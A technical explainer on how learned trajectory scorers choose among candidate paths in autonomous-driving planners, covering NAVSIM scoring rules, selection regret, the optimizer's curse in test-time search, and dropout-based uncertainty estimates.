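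Later scorers kept this design and added rules. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added heads for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, to cover unsafe behaviour that the earlier labels missed. The nine-network scorer of Li and colleagues combines its predictions using the EPDMS formula. When a rule doesn't apply to a scene, NAVSIM provides no label, so the network for that rule isn't trained on the candidate.

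### When progress outweighs a predicted collision

Putting predictions into the formula changes how it works. Take two invented candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted NC | Predicted EP | All other terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.960 |
| B | 0.995 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.948 |

B's score is 0.995 × (5 × 0.85 + 11) / 16. Candidate A scores higher because it makes slightly more progress, so the planner chooses it even though its predicted risk of an at-fault collision is 4 percent, eight times B's 0.5 percent.

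This can't happen with the simulator's true labels. If A hits another car, its NC is 0, so its score is 0 however much progress it makes. When a collision is uncertain, the network outputs an NC between 0 and 1. Here, that lowers A's score by only 4 percent instead of setting it to 0, and greater progress can outweigh the reduction.

The formula also determines how much predicted collision risk progress can offset. A candidate that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect scores 11/16, or 0.69. A candidate with full progress and otherwise perfect terms scores higher as long as its predicted collision risk is below 31 percent. NAVSIM limits this effect by discarding low progress scores when even the reference planner could not safely cover five metres.

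A is the correct choice for the benchmark because, if the predictions are accurate, it averages 0.960 over many such scenes, while B averages 0.948. But few people would decide how much collision risk to accept for more progress by maximising a benchmark average.

The example slightly exaggerates the problem, because a candidate that is more likely to collide will usually also have a lower predicted time-to-collision (TTC) term. If A's TTC is also 0.96, its score falls to 0.948 and the two candidates' scores are nearly equal.

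Engineers can also change the weight of collisions relative to progress. Kirby and colleagues write DrivoR's scoring formula with an exponent on each multiplied term. Squaring the NC values would give A 0.922 and B 0.944, so B would win. Hydra-MDP's tuned weights instead increase A's lead, because they give collisions an exponent of at most 1 and the group containing progress an exponent of at least 1.

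The choice of loss can change which trajectory the network chooses, even when the true risks stay the same. Li and colleagues use focal loss for the eight terms other than progress, to give more weight to rare failures. The output that minimises this loss differs from the true pass rate. Calculation gives an output of about 0.77 for a true pass rate of 96 percent and about 0.88 for 99.5 percent. With those values A scores 0.77 and B 0.84, so a network that learned this loss perfectly would choose B.

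### FIRE-Drive: adding information about where the danger is

A collision label records that a trajectory failed, but not where. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Drive*, tested whether a scorer does better with that information. Their planner draws a risk map of the surroundings, with high values where it detects an obstacle or doubts that the surface is drivable. The scorer uses this map in three ways:

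- A risk context gathers scene features for each candidate by cross-attention and passes them to the part that predicts the sub-scores.
- A risk bias adds the map's values to the attention matches, so that dangerous places get more weight.
- Risk supervision trains the attention to match the places where simulated candidates collided or left the road.

Adding these parts to a planner usually changes its candidates too, because the generator and scorer train together. In a separate experiment, the team therefore retrained three versions of the scorer on identical scene features and candidate trajectories, so that any difference in the results comes from the choice between candidates.

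| Scorer | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.4 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Without risk bias and risk supervision | 98.0 | 97.1 | 87.9 | 93.8 | 90.4 |
| Without risk context | 98.2 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 90.3 |

The full scorer is best on every term, so it didn't gain safety by driving more slowly. But the effect is small: a difference of 0.4 in NC amounts to about 50 collisions with other road users across NAVSIM's roughly 12,000 test scenes. Xie and colleagues give one result per scorer and no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be chance. They also removed the risk bias and the risk supervision together, so the results don't show how much the supervision adds by itself.

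In another experiment, they trained the generator on extra trajectories that scored higher than the human driver's. This raised the planner's PDMS from 89.0 to 90.3. Progress improved, but the terms for collisions and time to collision got worse. Adding the risk-aware scorer reversed the decline in those two terms and raised PDMS to 91.3.

### ZTRS: learning from rewards alone

Hydra-MDP still learns partly from human trajectories. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, removed them from the training target. Their planner, ZTRS, uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. Training maximises the average reward of its choices:

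J = Σₐ π(a | s) Ψ(s, a)

Here s is the scene, a is a trajectory in the vocabulary, π(a | s) is the probability the network gives that trajectory, and Ψ(s, a) is its reward. The reward is the trajectory's EPDMS, minus 0.2 if the trajectory differs too abruptly from the plan the network rated highest a moment earlier. The team then rescales the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

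Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to waiting, 0.3 to creeping and 0.2 to passing, and their rewards before rescaling are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The average reward, weighted by probability, is 0.63. Training then raises the probability of waiting, lowers that of passing, and hardly changes that of creeping, because its reward is close to the average.

Reinforcement learning usually tries a few actions at a time, so a network that starts from scratch rarely finds a good trajectory. ZTRS avoids this by using a fixed set of 16,384 trajectories that the simulator has scored in advance, so every training step can use the reward of every trajectory. In two training runs, this method reached an EPDMS of 85.3 and 85.5. REINFORCE, a standard method that samples trajectories, reached 75.0 and 72.6.

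A high π means choosing the trajectory tends to earn a high reward. It isn't the probability of driving safely, since two equally good trajectories can have very different values of π. ZTRS also has heads that predict the score on each rule, as in Hydra-MDP, and it combines these predictions with π to choose the final trajectory.

"Zero-human" describes only the training target. The network never learns which trajectory the human chose in a given scene, but its vocabulary comes from clustered trajectories in nuPlan, so human driving still determines which manoeuvres are available.

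Li, Chang and colleagues also trained the planner to imitate humans, and that version scored slightly higher on NAVSIM's ordinary test, with an EPDMS of 86.2 compared with 85.3. A version trained to imitate the trajectory with the highest EPDMS in each scene scored only 76.7. Many trajectories score well in a typical scene, and training the planner to match just one of them penalizes it for choosing the others.

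ZTRS did better on Navhard, a NAVSIM test of rare and dangerous situations, scoring 45.5 compared with 41.7 for GTRS-Dense, a similar scorer that learns from human driving. Part of this lead came from using only half the vocabulary during the test, since ZTRS scored 43.4 with all of it. ZTRS was slower, with a progress term of 66.7 in the recorded scenes compared with 72.8 for GTRS-Dense. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, GTRS-Dense scored 28.2, while ZTRS scored 32.9 according to the paper's table and 28.9 according to its text.

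The team also varied the reward, and here the trade-off from the two-candidate example appears in a trained planner:

| Reward includes | NC | EP | EC | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms only | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The total score rises by 13.3 points while the collision term falls by 0.8, and the version with the best overall score collides the most.

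### What the labels leave out

A scorer trained on simulator labels learns the rules that someone wrote into the simulator. PDMS had no term for traffic lights, so a car that ran a red light without hitting anything could get full marks. EPDMS added that term but still has none for the speed limit. Speeding therefore doesn't directly lower the score, though it may not raise it much because NAVSIM caps the progress term at 1.

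Training labels can also follow different rules from the benchmark that later grades the planner. The benchmark does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the recording, but Li, Chang and colleagues leave out this exception when training ZTRS. If the human used the opposite lane to pass a van, ZTRS learns to give that manoeuvre a low score.

Neither PDMS nor EPDMS measures how much room the car leaves to the side. A trajectory that passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian at 50 km/h can score 1 on every term, as long as the car would miss the pedestrian if it kept its speed and heading. Expert drivers rarely pass that close, so a scorer that learns from them would probably rank this trajectory low. Training on human driving can therefore lower the score of a risky trajectory that the rules miss. The rules can also penalise a trajectory that stays close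 to a human's path but ends in a collision.

In one scene that Li, Chang and colleagues illustrate, ZTRS gave a cyclist more room than the human driver had, although its reward includes nothing for leaving extra room. This may be because the network can't locate the cyclist exactly, so trajectories that leave more room get a higher reward on average. If so, a network that located cyclists more precisely might pass closer to them.

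## Why the highest score can go to a bad trajectory

A planner that drives the highest-scoring candidate can go wrong even when its candidate set contains a good trajectory. Selection regret measures how much quality the planner loses this way:

regret = max Q(τ) − Q(τ*)

Q(τ) is the quality a simulator later measures for a candidate, the maximum is over the whole candidate set, and τ* is the candidate the planner chose. Suppose the simulator gives 0.9 to waiting behind the stopped van, 0.6 to creeping forward and 0 to passing. A scorer that ranks creeping forward first has a regret of 0.3. If the generator had supplied only the passing trajectory, the regret would be zero even though the car would crash, so low regret doesn't prove that a planner drives well.

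How often a scorer picks the single best candidate can be a misleading measure of its quality. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), several scorers ranked the same 133 candidates, and the best candidate was the one closest to an expert driver's path over six seconds. One scorer picked it 12.65 percent of the time and another 12.12 percent, yet the second scorer's choices were closer to the expert's path on average. Many of the 133 are probably nearly identical to the best one, and choosing one of these adds very little distance from the expert's path.

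### Better candidates, slightly worse driving

In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a planner gets better candidates but keeps its old way of choosing between them. Their generator uses diffusion, which turns random noise into trajectories in small steps. They kept a selector based on imitating human drivers and replaced the basic generator with a stronger one. In later experiments, they used their full generator, first with the imitation selector and then with a learned scorer.

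| Generator | Selector | Best available quality | Chosen quality | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Imitation | 90.33 | 89.82 | 0.51 |
| Stronger | Imitation | 91.36 | 89.64 | 1.72 |
| Full | Imitation | 92.93 | 90.43 | 2.50 |
| Full | Learned scorer | 92.93 | 92.31 | 0.62 |

With the stronger generator, the best available trajectory improved by 1.03 points, but the chosen one got worse by 0.18. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this drop is small, but it appeared in all five training runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval (0.03 to 0.34) excludes zero. The larger effect was on regret, which more than tripled, so the car did not benefit from the better candidates.

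However, the lower half of the table shows that the full generator improved the driving even with the imitation selector. The gain over the basic generator was only 0.61 points, although the full generator's best candidates were 2.60 points better. With the learned scorer, the driving improved by nearly the full 2.60 points. The learned scorer chose the best candidate 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent for the imitation selector.

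*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports a similar pattern on NAVSIM. In one comparison, the best available PDMS rose from 96.94 to 99.77 and regret grew from 3.70 to 5.03, but the PDMS of the chosen trajectory still rose from 93.24 to 94.75. Better candidates therefore don't necessarily make the driving worse, but more of the remaining possible improvement then depends on the scorer choosing well among them.

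### Testing the trajectories that the car didn't drive

To measure regret, Pei and colleagues needed the outcome of every candidate from the same starting point:

1. They ran the planner normally in the nuPlan simulator and stopped at a planning cycle.
2. They copied the complete state of the simulation, including the ego vehicle, the other road users, the map, the route and the random state.
3. From this copy, they made the ego vehicle follow one candidate for eight seconds without replanning, and scored the result.
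4. They restored the copy and repeated the test for every other candidate.

In some tests the other road users repeated their recorded movements. In others they reacted to the ego vehicle, and the team reset their behaviour before each candidate so that all candidates started under the same conditions. The procedure covered 112,840 planning cycles over five training runs. Cycles a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the team calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead of single cycles. The best available quality also takes into account candidates that a rule mask had rejected, so regret includes the quality lost when the mask wrongly rejects a good trajectory.

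Following one plan for eight seconds is artificial because the planner normally replaces its plan after a tenth of a second, so a bad choice might do little harm in normal driving. Regret was lower in shorter tests. With the full generator and the imitation selector, it was 0.28 when the car followed each candidate for half a second and 2.50 when it followed each one for eight seconds.

In another experiment, the car followed the first choice of either the imitation selector or the learned scorer for a while, and then the full planner took over for the rest of the eight seconds. The learned scorer's runs ended 0.51 points ahead when the planner took over after half a second, and 1.90 points ahead when it took over after four seconds. In the four-second version, collisions occurred in 0.68 percent of the imitation selector's runs and 0.26 percent of the learned scorer's. Replanning thus repairs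 only some bad choices, since the new plan has to start from wherever the old one left the car.

Pei and colleagues attribute the growing regret to using likeness to human driving both to train the generator and to choose a trajectory, when a trajectory's quality depends on interactions, progress and the road ahead. This explanation is plausible, since the learned scorer uses such information and has much lower regret. But even scorers trained on exactly the right criteria make errors, and picking the highest score favours candidates that the scorer overrates.

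### The winner's score is usually too high

Suppose two candidates are equally good and the scorer's error on each is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each error averages zero. The planner picks the candidate with the higher score, and at least one error is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the winner's error averages +0.5. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

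The effect grows with the number of candidates. Let N equally good candidates have errors e₁ to e_N, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let M be the largest error, which belongs to the winner. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(t eᵢ)] = N exp(t²σ²/2)

E stands for the average over many scenes. The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second holds because exp(tM) is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. The last is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

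E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which leaves

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The limit is about 2.4σ for 20 candidates and about 4.2σ for a vocabulary of 8,192. If the errors are independent, the actual averages are lower, about 1.9σ and 3.8σ. With a σ of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the winner's score would then be too high by an average of about 0.04 with 20 candidates and nearly 0.08 with 8,192.

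This overestimate does no harm when all candidates are equally good, but it matters when they differ. Suppose one trajectory has a true quality of 0.95 and another has 0.90, again with a σ of 0.02. The worse one gets the higher score about 4 percent of the time. With 99 more trajectories of quality 0.90, the scorer is as accurate as before, but it has a hundred chances to overestimate a worse trajectory instead of one. The highest of those hundred scores averages 0.95, so a worse trajectory beats the good one about half the time.

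Errors of different sizes make the problem worse. Suppose an ordinary candidate has a true quality of 0.90 and a σ of 0.01, while an unusual swerve has a true quality of 0.80 and a σ of 0.10. The swerve gets the higher score about 16 percent of the time. If its σ were also 0.01, that would practically never happen. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that always picking the highest observed value can be worse than the best method by an unlimited amount, even if every error averages zero. The paper's remedy is to adjust each value by an offset that depends on how noisy that value is. Applying this to trajectories would require an estimate of the error size for each candidate, and the scorers described so far output only the scores.

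For a scorer trained on simulator labels, σ is the typical gap between its output and the true average label across all cases with the same input. Perfect training would eliminate this gap, and the winner's score would then be right on average. With finite training data, some of the gap remains.

### Errors that candidates share

In practice, the scorer's errors on different candidates aren't independent. It compares every candidate with the same scene tokens, so if it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it may overrate every candidate. An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

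To see how much this helps, split each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the separate parts have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). Only these parts affect the choice, and the limit becomes

E[M] ≤ σ√(1 − ρ) √(2 ln N)

With a correlation of 0.9, the limit for 8,192 candidates falls from 4.2σ to about 1.3σ. A trajectory vocabulary also contains many near-copies with nearly the same score and error, so there are far fewer than 8,192 separate chances for a mistake. This is one reason large vocabularies work as well as they do.

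But an error can also affect a whole group of candidates and not the rest. For example, if the scene tokens omit a cyclist, the scorer overrates every trajectory that crosses the cyclist's path but rates the others correctly. The overrated trajectories may then take all the top places, and adding more candidates from the same group doesn't help.

A scorer can be accurate over a whole dataset and still give its highest score to a bad trajectory. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example where a model is used to choose a single number, such as the dose of a treatment. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and its data come from random assignment, but the option with the best prediction is worth nothing. Optimising over the predictions leads to a region with little data, where the model's errors are large but hardly affect its average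 accuracy. For a trajectory scorer, such regions include trajectories that barely miss a collision and trajectories unlike any in its training data.

### Why near-misses are hard to learn

NAVSIM's labels change abruptly at the edge of a rule. A trajectory that keeps the ego vehicle's wheels five centimetres inside the drivable area gets a 1 for drivable-area compliance. If it shifts ten centimetres towards the edge, that term becomes 0, which makes the whole score 0. The scorer receives almost the same 24 numbers for both trajectories but has to predict 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

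To learn where the edge of the drivable area is, a scorer needs examples close to the edge on both sides, and a good generator produces few of them. In Li and colleagues' training scenes, 8.9 percent of MeanFuser's candidates and 15.8 percent of DiffusionDrive's left the drivable area, about as many as failed the collision test. But a candidate can leave the area by several metres, which gives the scorer little information about exactly where the edge is. Most of the candidates that stay inside overlap in a narrow, safe band.

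Li and colleagues therefore made extra training trajectories by shifting the human driver's path in two directions. One shift moves it sideways towards the edge of the drivable area. The other moves the car further along the same path, towards the vehicle ahead. The shift starts at zero at the car's current position and reaches its full size ten metres along the path, growing by this formula:

w(s) = u²(3 − 2u), where u = s/10, but at most 1

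Here s is the distance along the path in metres. At five metres, w is 0.5, so a full shift of one metre moves the path by half a metre. The path shifted sideways looks like the start of a lane change instead of a sudden jump.

Each shift produces up to four trajectories, one that barely obeys the rule and three that break it by increasing amounts. If the human kept one metre from the edge of the road, the targets are 30 centimetres inside the edge and 15, 35 and 60 centimetres beyond it. For a shift towards a vehicle ahead, the targets are a gap of 50 centimetres and overlaps of 20, 60 and 100 centimetres.

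A program finds the smallest shift that reaches each target. It runs NAVSIM's simulated controller during the search, because the controller doesn't follow a trajectory exactly and can smooth out a deviation of a few centimetres. The program skips a scene if the shifted trajectory would have to be longer than any the planner proposes.

The extra trajectories raised EPDMS by 0.4 points with DiffusionDrive and 0.3 with MeanFuser. Adding the same number of randomly chosen trajectories raised it by only 0.01 and 0.1, so most of the gain came from where the trajectories lay rather than how many there were. The gains are larger than the variation between the three training runs.

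The gains from the new examples are still modest. With MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the planner chose a trajectory that failed the collision or drivable-area test fell from 3.70 to 3.35 percent. Out of 12,146 scenes, that is about 43 fewer failures, with about 407 remaining. Progress and lane keeping got slightly worse. Choosing the best candidate every time would have given an EPDMS of 95.87 with DiffusionDrive and 94.33 with MeanFuser. The new examples reduced regret by only 5.5 and 6.9 percent, respectively, leaving it at 5.8 and 3.9 points.

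So a lack of examples near the edge explains only a small part of these scorers' regret, unless much better examples are possible. Another part may come from the planner's scene tokens, which may not locate a kerb precisely enough to show which side the wheels will be on.

### Searching for a high score

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOAD, a method that uses a scorer to search for new trajectories that the scorer would rate higher than the generator's candidates. TOAD and DrivoR both come from Valeo.

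This search finds better trajectories if the scorer is accurate, but otherwise it can find bad ones that the scorer rates too highly. TOAD therefore also tests a scorer more severely than a fixed list of candidates does.

TOAD uses the cross-entropy method, a standard way to search for good values by repeated sampling:

1. It takes the trajectory that the planner chose and converts it into controls, an acceleration and a turning rate for each step.
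2. It draws 64 random variations of these controls. Their initial spread is half that of the planner's own candidates, with a small minimum.
3. It converts each variation back into a trajectory with a simple model of how a car moves, and the scorer rates it.
4. It keeps the best eight, calculates their mean and spread, and draws the next 64 variations from around that mean.
5. After five rounds it compares the trajectory at the final mean with the planner's original choice and outputs the one with the higher score, after a deduction for discomfort.

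Planners with a fixed vocabulary get 100 rounds instead of five. During the search, TOAD maximises

J(u) = S(τ) − 0.5 × (distance from the original controls)² − 0.05 × discomfort

Here u is the controls, τ is the resulting trajectory and S is the scorer's output. The second term keeps the search close to the planner's choice, where Xu and colleagues expect the scorer to be more reliable. Further away, the scorer might give a high score to a trajectory it can't evaluate reliably.

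They ran the main test on Navhard, which continues recorded scenes with computer-generated images that can be blurred or distorted. With its own scorer, the search raised DrivoR's EPDMS from 54.6 to 56.3. It also improved all five other planners they tested there. In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, DrivoR's score rose from 39.7 to 49.9 on scenes from the nuScenes dataset but fell from 44.2 to 42.8 on scenes from Waymo.

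### Swapping the scorer

Xu and colleagues then kept DrivoR's generator but replaced the scorer that guides the search. They tried two replacements, GTRS-A and the scorer from SparseDriveV2. In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GTRS-A on a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 trajectories.

| Scorer | EPDMS when it ranks DrivoR's candidates | EPDMS when it guides the search | EPDMS with safeguards |
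|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 54.6 | 56.3 | Not tested |
| GTRS-A | 38.2 | 24.7 | 54.2 |
| SparseDriveV2's | 39.0 | 40.1 | 54.8 |

Using GTRS-A to search for trajectories cut DrivoR's result by more than half, even though each new trajectory's GTRS-A score, after the deduction for discomfort, was at least as high as that of the trajectory it replaced.

The ranking column shows that SparseDriveV2's scorer lost 15.6 points just from choosing among DrivoR's candidates, and searching did not add to the loss. GTRS-A lost 16.4 points from ranking and another 13.5 from searching. So both scorers ranked DrivoR's trajectories poorly, but only GTRS-A got much worse as the search moved towards higher scores.

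Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2's scorer learned from fixed lists of trajectories, so their training didn't determine how they should rate trajectories not on those lists. DrivoR's scorer trained alongside a generator and had to rate its changing proposals. For the other two scorers, the search results are off-distribution, meaning unlike their training data.

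An experiment with Hydra-MDP, which uses the same vocabulary as GTRS-A, fits this explanation. EPDMS fell only from 40.9 to 40.3 when GTRS-A ranked Hydra-MDP's candidates, but it fell to 38.1 when GTRS-A guided a search for new trajectories. The results in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* also fit, though the differences are smaller. That planner proposes trajectories and then refines them, with a separate scorer for each stage. The first scorer reached a PDMS of 94.42 on the initial proposals but 93.53 on the refined ones, while the second reached 93.86 on the initial proposals and 94.72 on the refined ones.

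The explanation is still a hypothesis, as Xu and colleagues write. The three scorers also differ in their image networks and other parts of training, and nobody trained the same scorer once on a fixed list and once alongside a generator. Scorers trained on a fixed list can also transfer to generated trajectories to some extent. Li, Yao and colleagues gave a related scorer, GTRS-Dense, 100 trajectories from a generator it had never trained with. It reached an EPDMS of 36.7 on Navhard, compared with 25.6 for picking one at random and 39.7 with its own vocabulary.

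DrivoR's scorer isn't reliable everywhere either. EPDMS fell from 40.9 to 37.3 when the scorer could pick any of the several thousand trajectories in Hydra-MDP's vocabulary. It rose to 49.7 when the scorer guided a search that started from Hydra-MDP's choice and was penalized for moving far from it. We would expect this from the optimizer's curse, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of candidates from the effect of their unfamiliarity to the scorer.

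### Safeguards, and the scenes that got worse

Xu and colleagues also tried a more cautious search with the two weaker scorers. It stops early if the scorer's confidence in the best variations falls below 80 percent of its starting value. It then keeps the new trajectory only if the planner's original scorer also scores it higher than the old one.

These safeguards brought the results back to 54.2 with GTRS-A and 54.8 with SparseDriveV2's scorer, about the same as DrivoR without any search, so searching still gave almost no benefit. The team tested both safeguards together, so it isn't clear which one did more. The second gives DrivoR's own scorer a veto, which may account for most of the recovery. A planner whose only scorer is unreliable would have no better scorer to check it against.

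Even when DrivoR's scorer guides it, the search worsens the results in many individual scenes. The team counted these scenes for DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad, a planner that generates new candidates for each scene. The ranges below cover all three.

| Benchmark | Scenes that got worse | Scenes that lost more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM with PDMS | 18–28% | 2–4% |
| Navhard with EPDMS | 21–35% | 5–17% |

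Most of the losses were small reductions in progress with no effect on the safety terms. The severe ones included cases where the car left the drivable area in a narrow corridor, followed another vehicle too closely or came into conflict with crossing traffic. Such cases can go unnoticed when the average rises by 1.7 points, and the scorer can't flag them because it rated the new trajectory at least as highly as the old one.

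Searching longer doesn't solve this. On a smaller test set, iPad's EPDMS peaked after five rounds and then declined, while the search kept optimising the same scorer. Xu and colleagues point to the gap between the scorer's output and the real EPDMS. For example, the scorer doesn't predict extended comfort, an EPDMS term that compares each plan with the previous one. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original controls lowered EPDMS by 4.5 points with DrivoR and 4.1 with iPad.

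*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search that keeps a reference trajectory and checks every proposed refinement against it. The search reduced the share of scenes with a score of zero from 1.63 to 1.13 percent. This is a net reduction, because the search raised some scenes above zero but caused new failures in others.

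## Dropout in training and in operation

Engineers use dropout in training to make networks more reliable on new data, and they normally turn it off before the network drives. A scorer that overrates a trajectory normally does so every time it receives the same input, but dropout left on during driving can add an error that varies from one run to the next.

### Random masks during training

Dropout sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero at random. The pattern of which units (the sources of those numbers) stay on is called a mask. According to *Dropout*, a documentation page for the neural network library PyTorch, the software zeroes each number with probability p, using a new mask for every pass through the network, and multiplies the remaining numbers by 1/(1 − p).

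In *Dropout internal implementation*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, a programmer applied 50 percent dropout to the numbers 2 and 3. One run returned 0 and 6, and another returned 4 and 0. The surviving number doubled each time, although the programmer had expected it to stay the same. The doubling gives the next layer the same input on average as it would receive without dropout. The four equally likely results, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 6), average to (2, 3).

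Dropout reduces overfitting, which is when a network learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose one unit in a scorer lowers the score whenever a vehicle is ahead, and another learns to cancel that effect in a few training scenes from one street. The pair fits those scenes but may fail in others. PyTorch's documentation calls this mutual dependence co-adaptation. With dropout, one of the two units is often missing, so the cancellation fails and the loss rises. Training therefore tends to produce units that are useful on their own and to spread important information over several of them.

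### The switch that turns it off

PyTorch networks have a training mode and an evaluation mode. In evaluation mode, dropout returns its input unchanged, so it doesn't make the scores random on the road unless someone has left it on, by design or by mistake. The random masks used in training influence the weights the network learns, which are fixed once training ends. Training with a different seed may produce a scorer that ranks the same trajectories differently.

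The simplest mistake is forgetting to switch the network to evaluation mode. A subtler one arises because PyTorch offers dropout in two forms, as a reply in the forum thread *Will eval mode disable this dropout?* explains. The usual form follows the network's mode, while the other has its own on-off setting. Programmers can use that setting to keep dropout on deliberately, but if they fix it to "on", the scores will still be random after the rest of the network is in evaluation mode. Engineers can check for this by scoring one stored input repeatedly and comparing the results.

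### How much it would change a score

Suppose a score is the sum of contributions cᵢ from many units, as in the final layer of a scorer. Let q be the probability of keeping a unit, and let mᵢ be 1 if the mask keeps unit i and 0 if it doesn't. With dropout on, the score is

S = Σᵢ mᵢcᵢ / q

The average of mᵢ is q, so the average of S is Σcᵢ, the score without dropout. The variance of mᵢ is q(1 − q). Multiplying mᵢ by cᵢ/q multiplies its variance by cᵢ²/q², and the variances of independent terms add up, so

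Var(S) = Σᵢ (cᵢ²/q²) × q(1 − q) = ((1 − q)/q) Σᵢ cᵢ²

With 100 contributions of 0.01 each and 10 percent dropout, the average score is 1 and the variance is (0.1/0.9) × 100 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.033. The scores of many rival candidates differ by less than this. In the earlier example where progress outweighed a predicted collision, the two scores were 0.012 apart.

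The effect can also be much larger, because the variance depends on the squares of the contributions. If 55 units contribute +0.1 each and 45 contribute −0.1 each, the score is again 1, but its standard deviation is 0.33. The formula is exact only for dropout applied just before the final sum. When dropout comes earlier in the network, later layers can enlarge or shrink the error.

Dropout's effect on the choice also depends on whether the candidates share a mask. Suppose a second candidate has 98 contributions of 0.01, for a score of 0.98. If each candidate has its own mask, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.047, and the worse candidate scores higher about a third of the time. If they share a mask and 80 of each candidate's contributions come from the same units, the errors from those units cancel. The standard deviation of the gap then falls to 0.021, and the worse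 candidate scores higher roughly one time in six.

Dropout in the scene encoder gives all candidates the same altered tokens, so part of the resulting error may cancel when their scores are compared. In the layers that process the candidates, PyTorch's standard dropout zeroes each number independently, so each candidate gets its own mask unless engineers make the candidates share one.

### GTRS drops trajectories, not units

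In GTRS-Dense, the scorer of Li, Yao and colleagues, "vocabulary dropout" removes whole candidate trajectories rather than units of the network. The training vocabulary contains 16,384 trajectories, and the software removes a random half of them for each batch, the group of examples the network processes before it adjusts its weights. In operation, the scorer rates a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories and another 100 from a diffusion generator.

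Removing half the vocabulary leaves 8,192 trajectories, about as many as the scorer handles in operation. The number can matter if candidates influence one another through self-attention, as they do in DrivoR. Li, Yao and colleagues also expect the changing selection to keep the scorer from overfitting to particular trajectories and to prepare it for candidates it hasn't seen.

On Navhard, a version trained without vocabulary dropout reached an EPDMS of 40.8 when it rated all 16,384 trajectories plus the generated ones. Using the shorter list in operation raised this to 42.0, and adding vocabulary dropout in training raised it further to 43.4. The paper gives one result for each version, so it isn't clear how much of these gains is due to chance.

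Vocabulary dropout adds no randomness in operation, but the diffusion generator still starts from random noise, so the candidate set can change even when the scene stays the same. Li, Yao and colleagues don't say whether the scorer's layers also use ordinary dropout. They didn't use vocabulary dropout for the scorer GTRS-A, so its poor results when guiding a search aren't evidence against vocabulary dropout.

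### Leaving dropout on as a warning signal

Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on in operation and runs the network several times on the same input. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Each run drops a different random set of units, so it in effect uses a slightly different network. If the training data determine the answer well, these networks should mostly agree, and if the data leave it open, they may not. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the method a mathematical basis in 2016 by showing that a network with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

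A car that uses this method can average several passes instead of following a single noisy output. Averaging T independent passes divides the standard deviation by √T, so ten passes would reduce the 0.033 in the example to about 0.011.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested the method on two networks they built to steer a simulated car directly from camera images. One predicted a steering angle, and the other chose among 200 narrow ranges of angles. They ran 128 passes per image, which a desktop computer could do at the simulator's rate of about six images a second.

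They then labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road, and checked whether the unsafe predictions had higher uncertainty. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Using the variance of the predicted angle as the uncertainty value gave an AUROC of 0.64, only slightly better than guessing.

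The second network reached 0.77 with a measure called mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many options. If half the passes put all their probability on turning left and the other half put it all on turning right, the average prediction has high entropy but each pass has none, so mutual information is high. If every pass gives left and right equal probability, mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore rises with disagreement between passes but not with uncertainty that they all share.

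Mutual information also tended to rise before crashes. An alarm set to predict crashes about three seconds ahead caught 73 percent of them but also went off in 28 percent of normal cases. Michelmore and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, trained a steering network on more than seven hours of recordings from a real car. The spread of its predictions grew on tighter bends, which were also rarer in the training data. They proposed using the spread to share control with a human driver:

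steering = (1 − σ) × network's command + σ × human's command

Here σ is proportional to the variance of the network's predictions, so the human has more influence when the passes disagree.

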